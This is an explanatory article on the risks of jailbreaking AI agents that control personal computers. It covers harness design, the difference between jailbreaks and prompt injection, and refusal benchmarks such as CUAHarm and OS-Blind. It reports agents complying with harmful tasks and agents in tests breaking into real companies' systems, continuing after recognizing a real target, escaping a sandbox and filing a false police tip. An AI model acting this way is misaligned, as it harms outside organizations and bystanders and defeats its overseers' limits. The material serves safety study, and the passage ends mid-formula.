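# Safety risks of jailbreaking an AI agent that has full control of a personal computer

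## How an AI agent operates a personal computer

A computer-use agent is a language model connected to software that lets it see a computer's screen and act through the mouse, the keyboard or typed commands. Its owner describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent opens programs, reads what they display, fills in fields and presses buttons. Like a chatbot, it can produce bad text when it goes wrong, but it can also send an email, delete a folder or order goods with someone else's money.

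Developers train these agents to refuse harmful tasks. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to do those tasks anyway. The resulting damage depends partly on the model and partly on how much of the computer the agent can access. An agent that controls a whole laptop, for example, can do things that an agent limited to two applications cannot.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a self-employed accountant asks an agent to copy the totals from a client's bank statement into a spreadsheet and email the result to the client. The agent does this in a loop, one small action at a time.

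The harness is the ordinary software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out the actions the model asks for. It starts each cycle by capturing an image of the screen, which it often shrinks. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reduces a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887, about a sixth of the original pixels, according to its manual page, *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. The harness sends the model this image along with the accountant's request, the developer's standing instructions and a record of the steps so far.

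The model uses this to write a short piece of text that names an action, such as clicking a certain point, typing a string of characters or pressing a key. The text has no effect on the laptop until the harness converts it into a real click or keystroke. The harness then waits for the window to respond and takes another screenshot. The model compares the new screenshot with what it expected and proposes the next action. In the accountant's case, one cycle opens the statement, another scrolls down to the total, and another switches to the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, or when the owner interrupts. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company that helped fund a leading test of these agents, puts the average task in that test at more than 300 steps.

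The same loop also works in a terminal, a window for operating a computer by typing commands. The model writes a command, which can be a single line that renames a thousand files. The harness runs the command and sends its text output back to the model in place of a screenshot.

Early agents made mistakes because they worked only from images of the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on the company's first product of this type, describes an agent that received screenshots and responded with cursor movements and keystrokes. When Operator had to copy a long random string, such as the keys that programs use as passwords with each other, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it misread them. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the general model on which OpenAI had built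 it.

Anthropic's current agents use the screen only as a last resort. In Claude Cowork, the company's desktop product for office work, the agent first looks for a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then tries a browser, and only then uses the mouse and keyboard, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Claude Code follows a similar order and can also run terminal commands. Anthropic chose this order for speed and reliability, but it means that much of what an agent does may never appear on the screen, where the owner could watch it.

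These routes overlap. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, asked Claude Code to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, then walked away from his machine. When he came back, he saw it open a window in his everyday Firefox browser and go to the page. He had not told it to use a browser. An agent that can run commands can start other programs, so a terminal gives it access to much more than text.

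### The model and its instructions

The developer shapes the model's choices in this loop by training it and giving it written instructions. OpenAI first used supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, to teach Operator to read a screen and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, to teach Operator to reason and recover from errors.

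In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. For an agent, this training has to cover actions as well as text. OpenAI had Operator refuse to buy illicit goods or carry out bank transactions, and intended it to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid stock trading, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces, but warns users that these guardrails "aren't absolute".

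The developer puts the written instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the user's request and which the user normally never sees. For one coding test described in *GPT-6 Astra*, a model launch announcement from September 2026, OpenAI gave the model standing instructions that included "avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". A firm selling an agent to accountants could use the system prompt to tell the agent never to email a client without asking.

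Training and the system prompt share a weakness because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any words visible in a screenshot all enter the model as input to a single computation. Training makes the model likely to prioritize the developer's instructions, but cannot guarantee it. By contrast, if the harness blocks the banking application, the model's request to open it fails, however persuasive the text that led to the request.

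### What the operating system allows

The harness runs on the operating system, macOS or Windows on most laptops, which controls what each program can access, largely by user account. A program normally runs under the account of the person who started it and can open most of the files that person can open. An administrator account has further rights, such as installing software for every user and changing security settings. The owner of a personal laptop usually has an administrator account, although both systems require a password or an extra approval before a program can use all of that account's rights.

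On macOS, an agent needs two more permissions. Accessibility lets a program click, type and scroll in other programs, and Screen Recording lets it see what they display. Claude Code asks for both the first time it needs the screen. The owner grants them to the controlling program as a whole, so any narrower limit, such as Anthropic's practice of asking before Claude uses each application, has to come from the harness.

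Saved logins are outside this system of accounts and permissions. When someone signs in to a website, the site stores a small token, called a session cookie, in the browser. For days or weeks afterwards, the site treats whoever uses that browser as the account holder. An agent using the same browser usually doesn't need a password or a code from a phone, and to a bank, for example, its clicks look like the customer's.

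### The accountant's laptop

The accountant in the example works alone from one administrator account, and she stays signed in to nearly everything because she uses it all day. The example is invented, but nothing on her laptop is unusual.

| On the laptop | What an agent finds there |
|---|---|
| Email program | Signed in, with years of client correspondence; password-reset messages for her other accounts arrive here |
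| Browser | Saved sessions with her bank, the tax authority's website and an online bookkeeping service |
| Client tax files | A folder of returns, bank statements and identity numbers belonging to several dozen people |
| Spreadsheet program | Workbooks with the current year's figures, some of them linked to the tax files |
| Password manager | Locked at first; open for the rest of the session once she has typed the master password |
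| Cloud backup | Signed in, and copying every changed file to a remote server within minutes |
| Terminal | A window in which commands run with her own rights |

An agent with full use of her account has all of this within its reach, which is everything it can read, change or send with the access it has. Some items give an agent more reach than others. When Anthropic's Claude Code asks to use a terminal, it displays a warning that approval amounts to giving access to the command line. For Finder, the Mac's file browser, the warning is that the program can read or write any file.

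Anthropic strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, or work in applications that hold other people's personal information, which together cover most of an accountant's work. But there is commercial demand for these uses, because people most want to hand over tedious work with forms and figures, and that work tends to involve sensitive records. OpenAI's launch demonstrations for GPT-6 Astra included one of the model filling in a Form 1040, the American income tax return.

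### From a remote browser to the owner's desktop

Anthropic released its first preview of computer use for Claude in October 2024, according to the date in gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use Preview*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) credits that preview with pioneering the field. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's own servers while the user watched through a window. In February 2026, the search company Perplexity introduced a similar agent that navigates a virtual computer.

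A remote machine starts out nearly empty, with no tax files or password manager, so the accountant would expose her accounts to it one at a time, by signing in to each. Much can still go wrong once she has signed in, so OpenAI built a "watch mode" into Operator, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user went idle or moved to another page.

An agent on the owner's own desktop, by contrast, starts with everything already there. OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, made this arrangement popular. The technology site Futurism reported that OpenClaw users handed over their inboxes, messaging accounts and even cryptocurrency holdings. In March 2026 Anthropic brought computer use to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude also acts on the user's real desktop. Anthropic says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".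 A sandbox is an environment in which software outside the model enforces limits on files, programs and network connections.

Even when the agent works on the owner's desktop, the model normally runs in the provider's data centre and only the harness runs locally. Anything visible in the accountant's open windows, including a client's identity number, can therefore leave her laptop in a screenshot even if the agent does nothing wrong.

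OpenAI then made computer use central to GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets and forms "often at superhuman speed". Forlini adds that most people still did not routinely use such agents on their computers.

### How well current agents perform

The best-known measure of how well agents operate a computer is OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop and web applications from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the second version has 108 tasks and that the median task takes a skilled person roughly 1.6 hours. The graders check about 27 separate points per task and can report either the share of tasks an agent completed in full or a partial score, which is the average share of points it got right.

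Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newest partial scores, which cover only the part of OSWorld 2.1 that runs without an internet connection. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 89.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of version 2.0, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

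The leading agents are close, and which one is best depends on the test. The available comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the new model 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 and 5.2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are therefore almost level on this test, although Fable leads GPT-6 Astra by nearly ten points on OSWorld 2.1. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks, on which a fallback model had stepped in.

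Partial scores make all of these agents look more capable of finishing tasks than they are. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 77.67% at its highest effort setting but completed only 44.33% of the tasks in full. That is still about twice the best system's 20.6% in the paper that introduced the test. The full-completion rate is the useful figure for an accountant who wants a finished tax return, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do, because many harmful acts are short. An agent that fails two hundred steps into a tax return may have no trouble emailing a folder to a stranger, which takes only a handful of steps.

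An agent's speed affects whether anyone watches it work. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Few owners will watch for 40 minutes. Anthropic advises users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, but also tells them that Claude keeps working while they step away.

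## What counts as jailbreaking a computer-use agent

If an AI agent on an accountant's laptop emails a folder of client tax returns to a stranger, someone may have jailbroken it, but there are other possible causes. Someone at the keyboard may have asked for this without jailbreaking the agent, a web page may have contained hidden instructions, or the agent may have misread an innocent request. The same data leaks in each case, but the remedies differ. Better refusal training, for example, does little to prevent an agent from misreading a request.

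### The definition

An input counts as a jailbreak only if it gets around a refusal that the developer trained into the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out what it would normally refuse. A plain request for something harmful is therefore not a jailbreak if the model complies, because there was no refusal to get around.

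This suggests testing the same request with and without the trick. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 264 harmful prompts, both in their original form and rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The models gave the first 11.08% without any jailbreak, so the jailbreaks added about 7.6 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or because they failed to understand the rewritten prompts. The benchmark covers single text answers, not agents, but the same comparison works for actions.

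*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition. *O* is the set of objectives an agent may pursue, and *o*₀ is the objective in the user's prompt. A jailbreak attack occurs when *o*₀ ∉ *O*, meaning that the user wants something the agent should refuse whoever asks and whatever the reason, such as help with a biological weapon. By itself, this condition also fits a request made openly, with no trick. Safety training only approximates *O*, so an open request can succeed if the training didn't cover it, whereas a jailbreak uses a trick to defeat training that did.

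Whether an agent has been jailbroken depends on its actions, not its closing message. If the accountant's agent sends the folder and then writes a polite refusal, the jailbreak worked. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks against agents, that a filter can clean up the final answer while the planning and tool use stay unsafe.

### Four things people confuse with it

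In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Willison, who coined the term, distinguished it from jailbreaking in March 2024. He wrote that injection depends on an application joining trusted and untrusted text into one input, whereas jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. NIST, the US standards agency, had instead placed jailbreaking under "direct prompt injection" in a taxonomy that Willison criticized in January 2024.

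Jailbreaking and prompt injection usually have different victims. The jailbreaker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, so the harm tends to fall on other people. A prompt injection makes the agent act against its own user.

An injected instruction can also look ordinary. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one author reviewed all 45 injected tasks in two standard tests and found a plausible legitimate version of every one. For instance, a user might want an agent to send their passport and bank details to an outside address when a visa agency is preparing their application. Training a model to refuse harmful-sounding requests therefore cannot solve the problem, because the failure is obeying someone with no authority to give orders. An agent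 that follows the oven temperature in an online recipe is doing what its user wanted, so not every outside instruction is an injection. In their formal framework, Siu and colleagues count an instruction as an injection only if it comes from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

They reserve the term "direct prompt injection" for a user who overrides the developer's instructions to get something permissible in itself. If a vendor tells its agent never to email a client without asking first, and an accountant using it talks the agent out of asking, she has overridden the vendor's rule but hasn't jailbroken the model, because emailing clients isn't something the model refuses on safety grounds.

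In plain compliance, the user openly asks for something harmful, without using any trick, and the agent does it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that this is surprisingly common even among leading models.

An agent can cause harm that nobody asked for while carrying out an innocent request. It might delete too much or type a password into a fake login page. More rarely, it might pursue an aim of its own against the user's instructions, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment.

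Finally, a sandbox escape concerns where an agent can act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* defines it as a model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to reach systems the sandbox should keep it out of. An agent can do this while working on a task its user is entitled to set, and a jailbroken agent can do plenty of damage without escaping.

| Event | Who gives the instruction | Who usually suffers | Which safeguard fails |
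|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user, with a trick | Other people, or the owner if someone else is typing | Refusal training that would have stopped the plain request |
| Prompt injection | An outsider, through a page, email or file | The user, and anyone whose data the user holds | The separation between the user's orders and material the agent reads |
| Plain compliance | The user, openly | Other people | Refusal training that is missing or too weak to stop even a plain request |
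| Unasked harm | The user, who asks for something innocent | The user, or bystanders | The agent's judgment about the task and its surroundings |
| Sandbox escape | Anyone, or nobody: the agent may do it to finish a task | Owners of systems outside the sandbox | The limits that software places on the agent |

### Hard cases

A single incident can belong in two rows, and some incidents fit none of them neatly.

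Suppose a guest sits down at an accountant's unlocked laptop and tells the agent to send him a client's tax return. The harness passes on his words as the accountant's, and the operating system treats the agent's actions as hers. If the agent would have done the same for her, this is not a jailbreak, because the guest didn't need to trick it. Computer security has an older term for this, "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Siu and colleagues' formal framework has the same structure, in which the person asking has no permission to open the file, but the agent does and acts on its own permission. The system lacks a check on who is typing. If the agent refuses a request and the guest then tricks it into complying, he has jailbroken it, and the accountant may well be the victim.

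Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how agents treat people who are not their owners. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and terminals on virtual machines. The agents did most of what non-owners asked, even when the request had no clear purpose. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to give out a Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent forwarded it with the number included. The second incident is closer to a jailbreak, because the researcher got past a refusal by changing the request.

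A false claim of authority is harder to classify. Suppose a user falsely tells the agent that he is a security tester working with the owner's permission. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) classes false authorization, invented urgency and claimed exceptions as jailbreaks by social engineering, even if the user never tells the agent to ignore its rules. That seems right when the lie changes the outcome. If the agent would have complied anyway, as Shapira and colleagues' agents often did, the case is plain compliance or a confused deputy. A genuine tester would type the same sentence, so the agent cannot tell him from a liar by the text alone. It has to trust both, refuse both, or rely on proof from outside the conversation.

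Hidden text on a web page could order the agent to write fraudulent letters to the accountant's clients and also persuade it that such letters are allowed. Mia and colleagues separate how an instruction arrives from what it achieves. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. This one does, so under their rule it is both. Siu and colleagues would call it only an injection, because in their scheme jailbreaks come from authenticated users. Mia and colleagues' rule is more useful here because two safeguards have failed, and repairing one would not fix the other.

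Their rule needs refining because some developers also train models to ignore instructions found in web pages. Any successful injection against such a model gets around some safety training, so the rule would count it as a jailbreak. A better test is whether the agent would have refused the same request from its owner. The agent would normally email a file for its owner, so hidden text that makes it do this is only an injection. It should refuse to write fraudulent letters even for its owner, so hidden text that makes it write them is also a jailbreak. This test requires knowing what the user wanted, which is why *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections by the user's task and intentions as well as by the injected words.

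Splitting a harmful job into parts that each look harmless is also a jailbreak if the agent would refuse the whole job. Mia and colleagues list several attacks of this type, including one that spreads a request over many turns of conversation and another that chains together ordinary tool operations. Investigators have to look at the whole sequence, since each step may look harmless on its own.

In the last case, someone downloads an open-weight model and retrains it until it stops refusing. The agent then complies with harmful requests without being jailbroken, so a jailbreak success rate is meaningless for such a model. Maple and colleagues exclude changes to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from their benchmark, and Mia and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter them. The person probably also controls the harness and the computer, and can remove any limits placed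 on the agent there. An outsider can still attack the agent by injection, and the person who removed the safety training could be the one harmed.

### Harm when the request is innocent

OS-Blind, a benchmark published in April 2026, provides the clearest evidence that harm without a jailbreak is a separate problem. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, had experts write 300 tasks by hand, each beginning with an instruction an ordinary user might give. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's environment, such as a phishing page or a scam email. In the other 141, the work looks normal but doing it causes harm, for instance when the agent forwards a document containing passwords to someone outside. The agents worked in a virtual machine with invented personal data. Ding and colleagues scored outcomes, so only opening a phishing page counted as safe, but submitting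 a password did not.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 48.0%, while most of the open-weight agents exceeded 90%. Ding and colleagues ran every task three times and counted the agent as causing harm if it did so in any run, so these figures are higher than the rate for a single attempt. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, or about 30%. Fifty of the tasks used pop-ups written to mislead the agent, which are close to prompt injection. Without those tasks, the rates would be about 69% for Sonnet and 49% for Opus, so the pop-ups do not explain the high rates. Both Claude models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

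Ding and colleagues also rewrote all the tasks except the pop-ups as openly malicious instructions, and the agents then caused harm much less often. The Claude models' refusal training therefore worked when the request stated the harm, but mostly failed when the harm emerged later. When these models refused, they almost always did so at the first step.

Records of individual runs show some of the reasons. In the tasks with malicious setup scripts, both Claude models followed the project's instructions and ran the scripts without reading them. In another task, Opus correctly identified a gambling website but still wrote a trading guide for it. A standing instruction to look for harm and refuse it helped only partly. On 50 tasks where Opus had failed every time, the instruction cut its failure rate to 50% and Sonnet's from 98% to 84%.

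The same benchmark shows that a job can be split without bad intent. Some systems use one model to plan a task and another to carry out the steps, and in one of them Sonnet's harm rate rose to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone and replaced the user's instruction with the planner's full list of steps. The harm rate rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. The starting rate was above zero because Sonnet refused less reliably when they reran the original tasks. Whether a model "would normally refuse" is therefore a matter of frequency, and one refusal followed by one success is weak evidence of a jailbreak.

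OS-Blind often puts something dangerous in the agent's environment. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm when both the request and the environment are harmless. It excludes simple slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, and keeps cases where the agent deliberately worked toward something unsafe that its user had not wanted. In the paper's main example, a user wants an account with limited rights, and the agent turns on password logins for the entire machine, which makes it easier to break into.

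AutoElicit, a tool from Jones and colleagues, rewords an ordinary task, runs the agent, and rewords the task again, up to ten times, until the agent does something harmful. Other models check that each version is still realistic and harmless. The researchers began with 361 reworded versions of 66 tasks. AutoElicit got Claude Haiku 4.5 to act harmfully on up to 72.5% of the versions that involved the operating system and 60.8% of those that spanned several applications. For Opus 4.5, on a smaller sample of 120, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%.

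These success rates come from a determined search, so they don't measure how often an ordinary request will go wrong. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on 79.5% of the cases they checked that it had marked harmful. The prompts never ask for harm, which distinguishes this search from jailbreaking, even though both can involve rewording a prompt until the model misbehaves. One recurring trigger was a vague request to clean something up, such as an accountant might make about a folder of client files, which led agents to delete too much.

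### Agents that entered real systems during tests

An agent can break into real organizations' computers without being jailbroken, as several did during safety tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the systems of three outside organizations. The testers had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

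Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords from a real company and got into a database. In all four runs, it continued after recognizing the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third, unreleased model stopped once it concluded its target was real.

The testers had asked these models for an attack and had not tricked them into it. The models still had their safety training, although Anthropic had switched off the additional filters and monitoring it uses for released products. The route to the internet was open, so the models did not have to escape from a sandbox. OpenAI's models did escape in a separate incident disclosed on 21 July, when they exploited an unknown flaw to leave a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

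Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and was also blaming the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Both explanations seem to apply, because the open connection made the intrusions possible but does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying a real company.

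Anthropic reported less serious cases in October, some from tests unrelated to hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

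## How often agents refuse harmful tasks from their users

Models tend to refuse harmful requests less often when they can act on a computer than when they can only write an answer. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2024, although the size of the gap depends on the model, the kind of harm and the standing instructions the agent receives. A model's good safety record in chat is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe as an agent controlling a computer. In many of the failures, the agent carries out an openly harmful request without being jailbroken.

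### Browser agents in 2024

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of how the same models handle the same harmful requests in chat and in a web browser. They collected 100 harmful requests for a browser agent, some their own and some from existing safety tests, and called the set BrowserART. They also built 40 imitation websites and hosted them locally so that the agents would not post on real social networks or government pages.

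*A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The 74% came from asking directly, without a jailbreak. When the researchers combined several jailbreak methods, the agent complied every time. When people reworded the 100 requests, GPT-4o attempted 98 of them and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, attempted 63.

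Browser access weakened some models' refusals more than others. The gap between chat and browser was widest for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and narrowest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. The survey describes similar results from other teams. One web agent complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks that its underlying model had refused every time in chat. Putting a model inside a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average.

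All the models tested in BrowserART are long out of date. Its main counts also include failed attempts, and an agent that tries to take over an account but can't navigate the menus has done no damage.

### CUAHarm: checking the machine afterwards

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested whether agents complete harmful tasks. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks, none of which uses a jailbreak. In 52 of them, the agent must change or search a computer, for example by switching off its firewall, adding a hidden administrator account, falsifying a company's revenue figure or erasing the system's logs. The other 52 are common malicious chatbot prompts, such as requests for a fake news story or for instructions on making an illegal drug.

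Before each run, the test software reset a Linux machine in an isolated sandbox to a saved state. The model then worked through the terminal for up to 15 steps. For the computer tasks, a fixed rule determined success from the final state of the machine. For example, the firewall task counted as a success only if the system reported that the firewall was off, whatever the agent claimed. The researchers counted a failed task as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined it, so the refusal and completion rates do not add up to 100%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent tried and failed.

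The table gives the results for all nine models, in percent. "Agent" means a model working through the terminal, except in the last column.

| Model | Common prompts refused in chat | Common prompts refused as agent | Computer tasks refused as agent | Computer tasks completed as agent | Computer tasks completed by graphical interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 88.5 | 55.8 | 42.3 | 21.2 |
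| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 69.2 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2 | 78.8 | 44.2 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.3 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 59.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 98.1 | 36.5 | 51.9 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 82.7 | 1.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6 | 65.4 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 57.7 | 32.7 | 1.9 | 80.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5 | 55.8 | 9.6 | 65.4 | 17.3 |

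On average, the models completed about 65% of the computer tasks and refused 23%. Even GPT-5, the most cautious of them on these tasks, completed 22 of the 52. Most runs took ten steps or fewer.

The chat comparison covers only the common prompts, because a chatbot has no tools for tasks such as switching off a firewall. Refusals of these prompts fell from an average of 86% in chat to 72% when the models worked as agents, and harmful completions rose from about 14% to 28%. The number of harmful completions rose from two to eleven for Claude Sonnet 4, from three to sixteen for GPT-4o, and from four to six for GPT-5, but fell from fifteen to nine for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

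Part of this gap may come from the system prompts. Agents and chatbots received identically worded requests, but the agents' prompt included instructions to "try your best" and not to give up easily. It also limited their replies to a short reflection followed by commands or one of three status codes, which left no obvious way to decline. For requests for "unrestricted information", the prompt directed them to save a comprehensive answer to a file. The chatbots had an ordinary assistant's prompt, and Tian and colleagues list their interfaces as the companies' public chat websites, where a company can add its own protections. The experiment cannot separate the effect of acting from the effect of the agents' instructions. Real products also give agents instructions that favour finishing the job, so the result is still relevant to them, but it does not show that access to a terminal alone makes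 refusal less likely.

Refusal rates differed more between types of request within the agent setting. With the same system prompt and terminal, the models refused 72% of the common prompts but only 23% of the computer tasks. The pressure to comply was equal, so something about the tasks must explain the difference. Developers may have trained models more heavily to refuse requests for drug recipes than requests to turn off firewalls. Another possibility is that many computer tasks could be legitimate. A machine's owner may well want to turn off its firewall or list the access keys stored on it, and the system prompt gave the agent the machine's password, as an owner might.

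#### Unwilling or unable

A model that fails a harmful task may have been unwilling or unable to do it. To tell these apart, Tian and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the computer tasks with the same structure and difficulty. The model refused 30.8% of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. It completed 31 harmful tasks (59.6%) and 43 harmless ones (82.7%). Refusal training therefore prevented some harm that the model could have done, but only a minority of it, since the model still completed about 72% as many harmful tasks as harmless ones. The researchers ran this control on only one model.

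Models seem to complete fewer harmful tasks through a graphical interface than in a terminal because they are worse at using it, not because they refuse more often. The average completion rate fell from 65% in the terminal to 28% when the models had to read screenshots and click, while the refusal rate barely changed, from 23% to 25%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the computer tasks through the graphical interface, even though it refused fewer than half of them. When asked to disable a firewall, models would open a browser or an office program by mistake and get stuck there.

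Difficulty using a graphical interface does not stop every agent from completing harmful tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, which was built to operate such interfaces, completed 42% of the computer tasks and refused only 4%. When told to disable the firewall, it opened a terminal from the desktop and typed the command. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well with the mouse as without it. Agents have since become far better at using a screen, so their clumsiness protects owners much less than it did in 2025.

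Tian and colleagues also conclude that newer models are more dangerous as agents, but their evidence is thin. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three more terminal tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed four more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but each model attempted each task only once. In contrast, GPT-5 completed eight fewer than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed three fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

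#### Misuse beyond computer security

CUAHarm's tasks focus heavily on hacking and sabotage. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms, including harassment, copyright infringement, disinformation and data theft. Its 150 tasks build on OSWorld, the desktop test described earlier, so the agents had to work in ordinary programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes.

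OS-Harm tested models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them tended to comply directly with many of the deliberate misuse requests. An automated judge decided whether each run was safe. Its agreement with human reviewers was good but imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1. The OS-Harm results make it less likely that the compliance in CUAHarm came only from hacking tasks that an owner might innocently request, because OS-Harm includes requests for harassment, which have no innocent explanation.

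### What current models refuse

Anthropic tests how its models respond to malicious requests when they act as coding and computer-use agents. Mythos 5.1 refused these requests about as often as recent Claude models did, and it still helped with harmless security tasks.

More capable models have therefore not clearly refused more often. Mythos 5.1 is the model underneath Fable 5.1, which was the most capable publicly available model at its release, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its safety report. An earlier model, Mythos 5, scored between two of its predecessors on Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests.

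Unlike Mythos, Fable has classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests, so the Mythos results don't reflect the added protection in Fable. When a Fable classifier blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it instead. The classifiers on the original Fable 5 looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). They could catch a request to break into a network, but requests to harass a former colleague or forge an invoice fall outside those subjects, so refusing them depends more on the model's own training.

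In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that some of Anthropic's harmlessness scores had fallen for Fable 5.2, the newest version. He was not very worried, because most were still very high and he suspected that the model was often right where the grading marked it wrong.

#### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests do not require the model to operate a desktop.

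OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests of the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product, so the results should understate how hard the product is to jailbreak. For one set of tests, OpenAI had attack models write a fixed list of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity to get past its GPT models. Older models therefore do badly on the list by design, which makes Astra look better by comparison. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack model that was not used in Astra's training.

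In another set of tests, the attacker can read each reply and change tactics over several turns. OpenAI reports how the model's score depends on *n*, the number of attempts the attacker gets. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts, so its score stays the same or falls as *n* increases.

How quickly it falls depends on where the failures lie. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the rate implied by Astra's 91.5%, the chance of holding out would be

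(1 − 0.085)ⁿ

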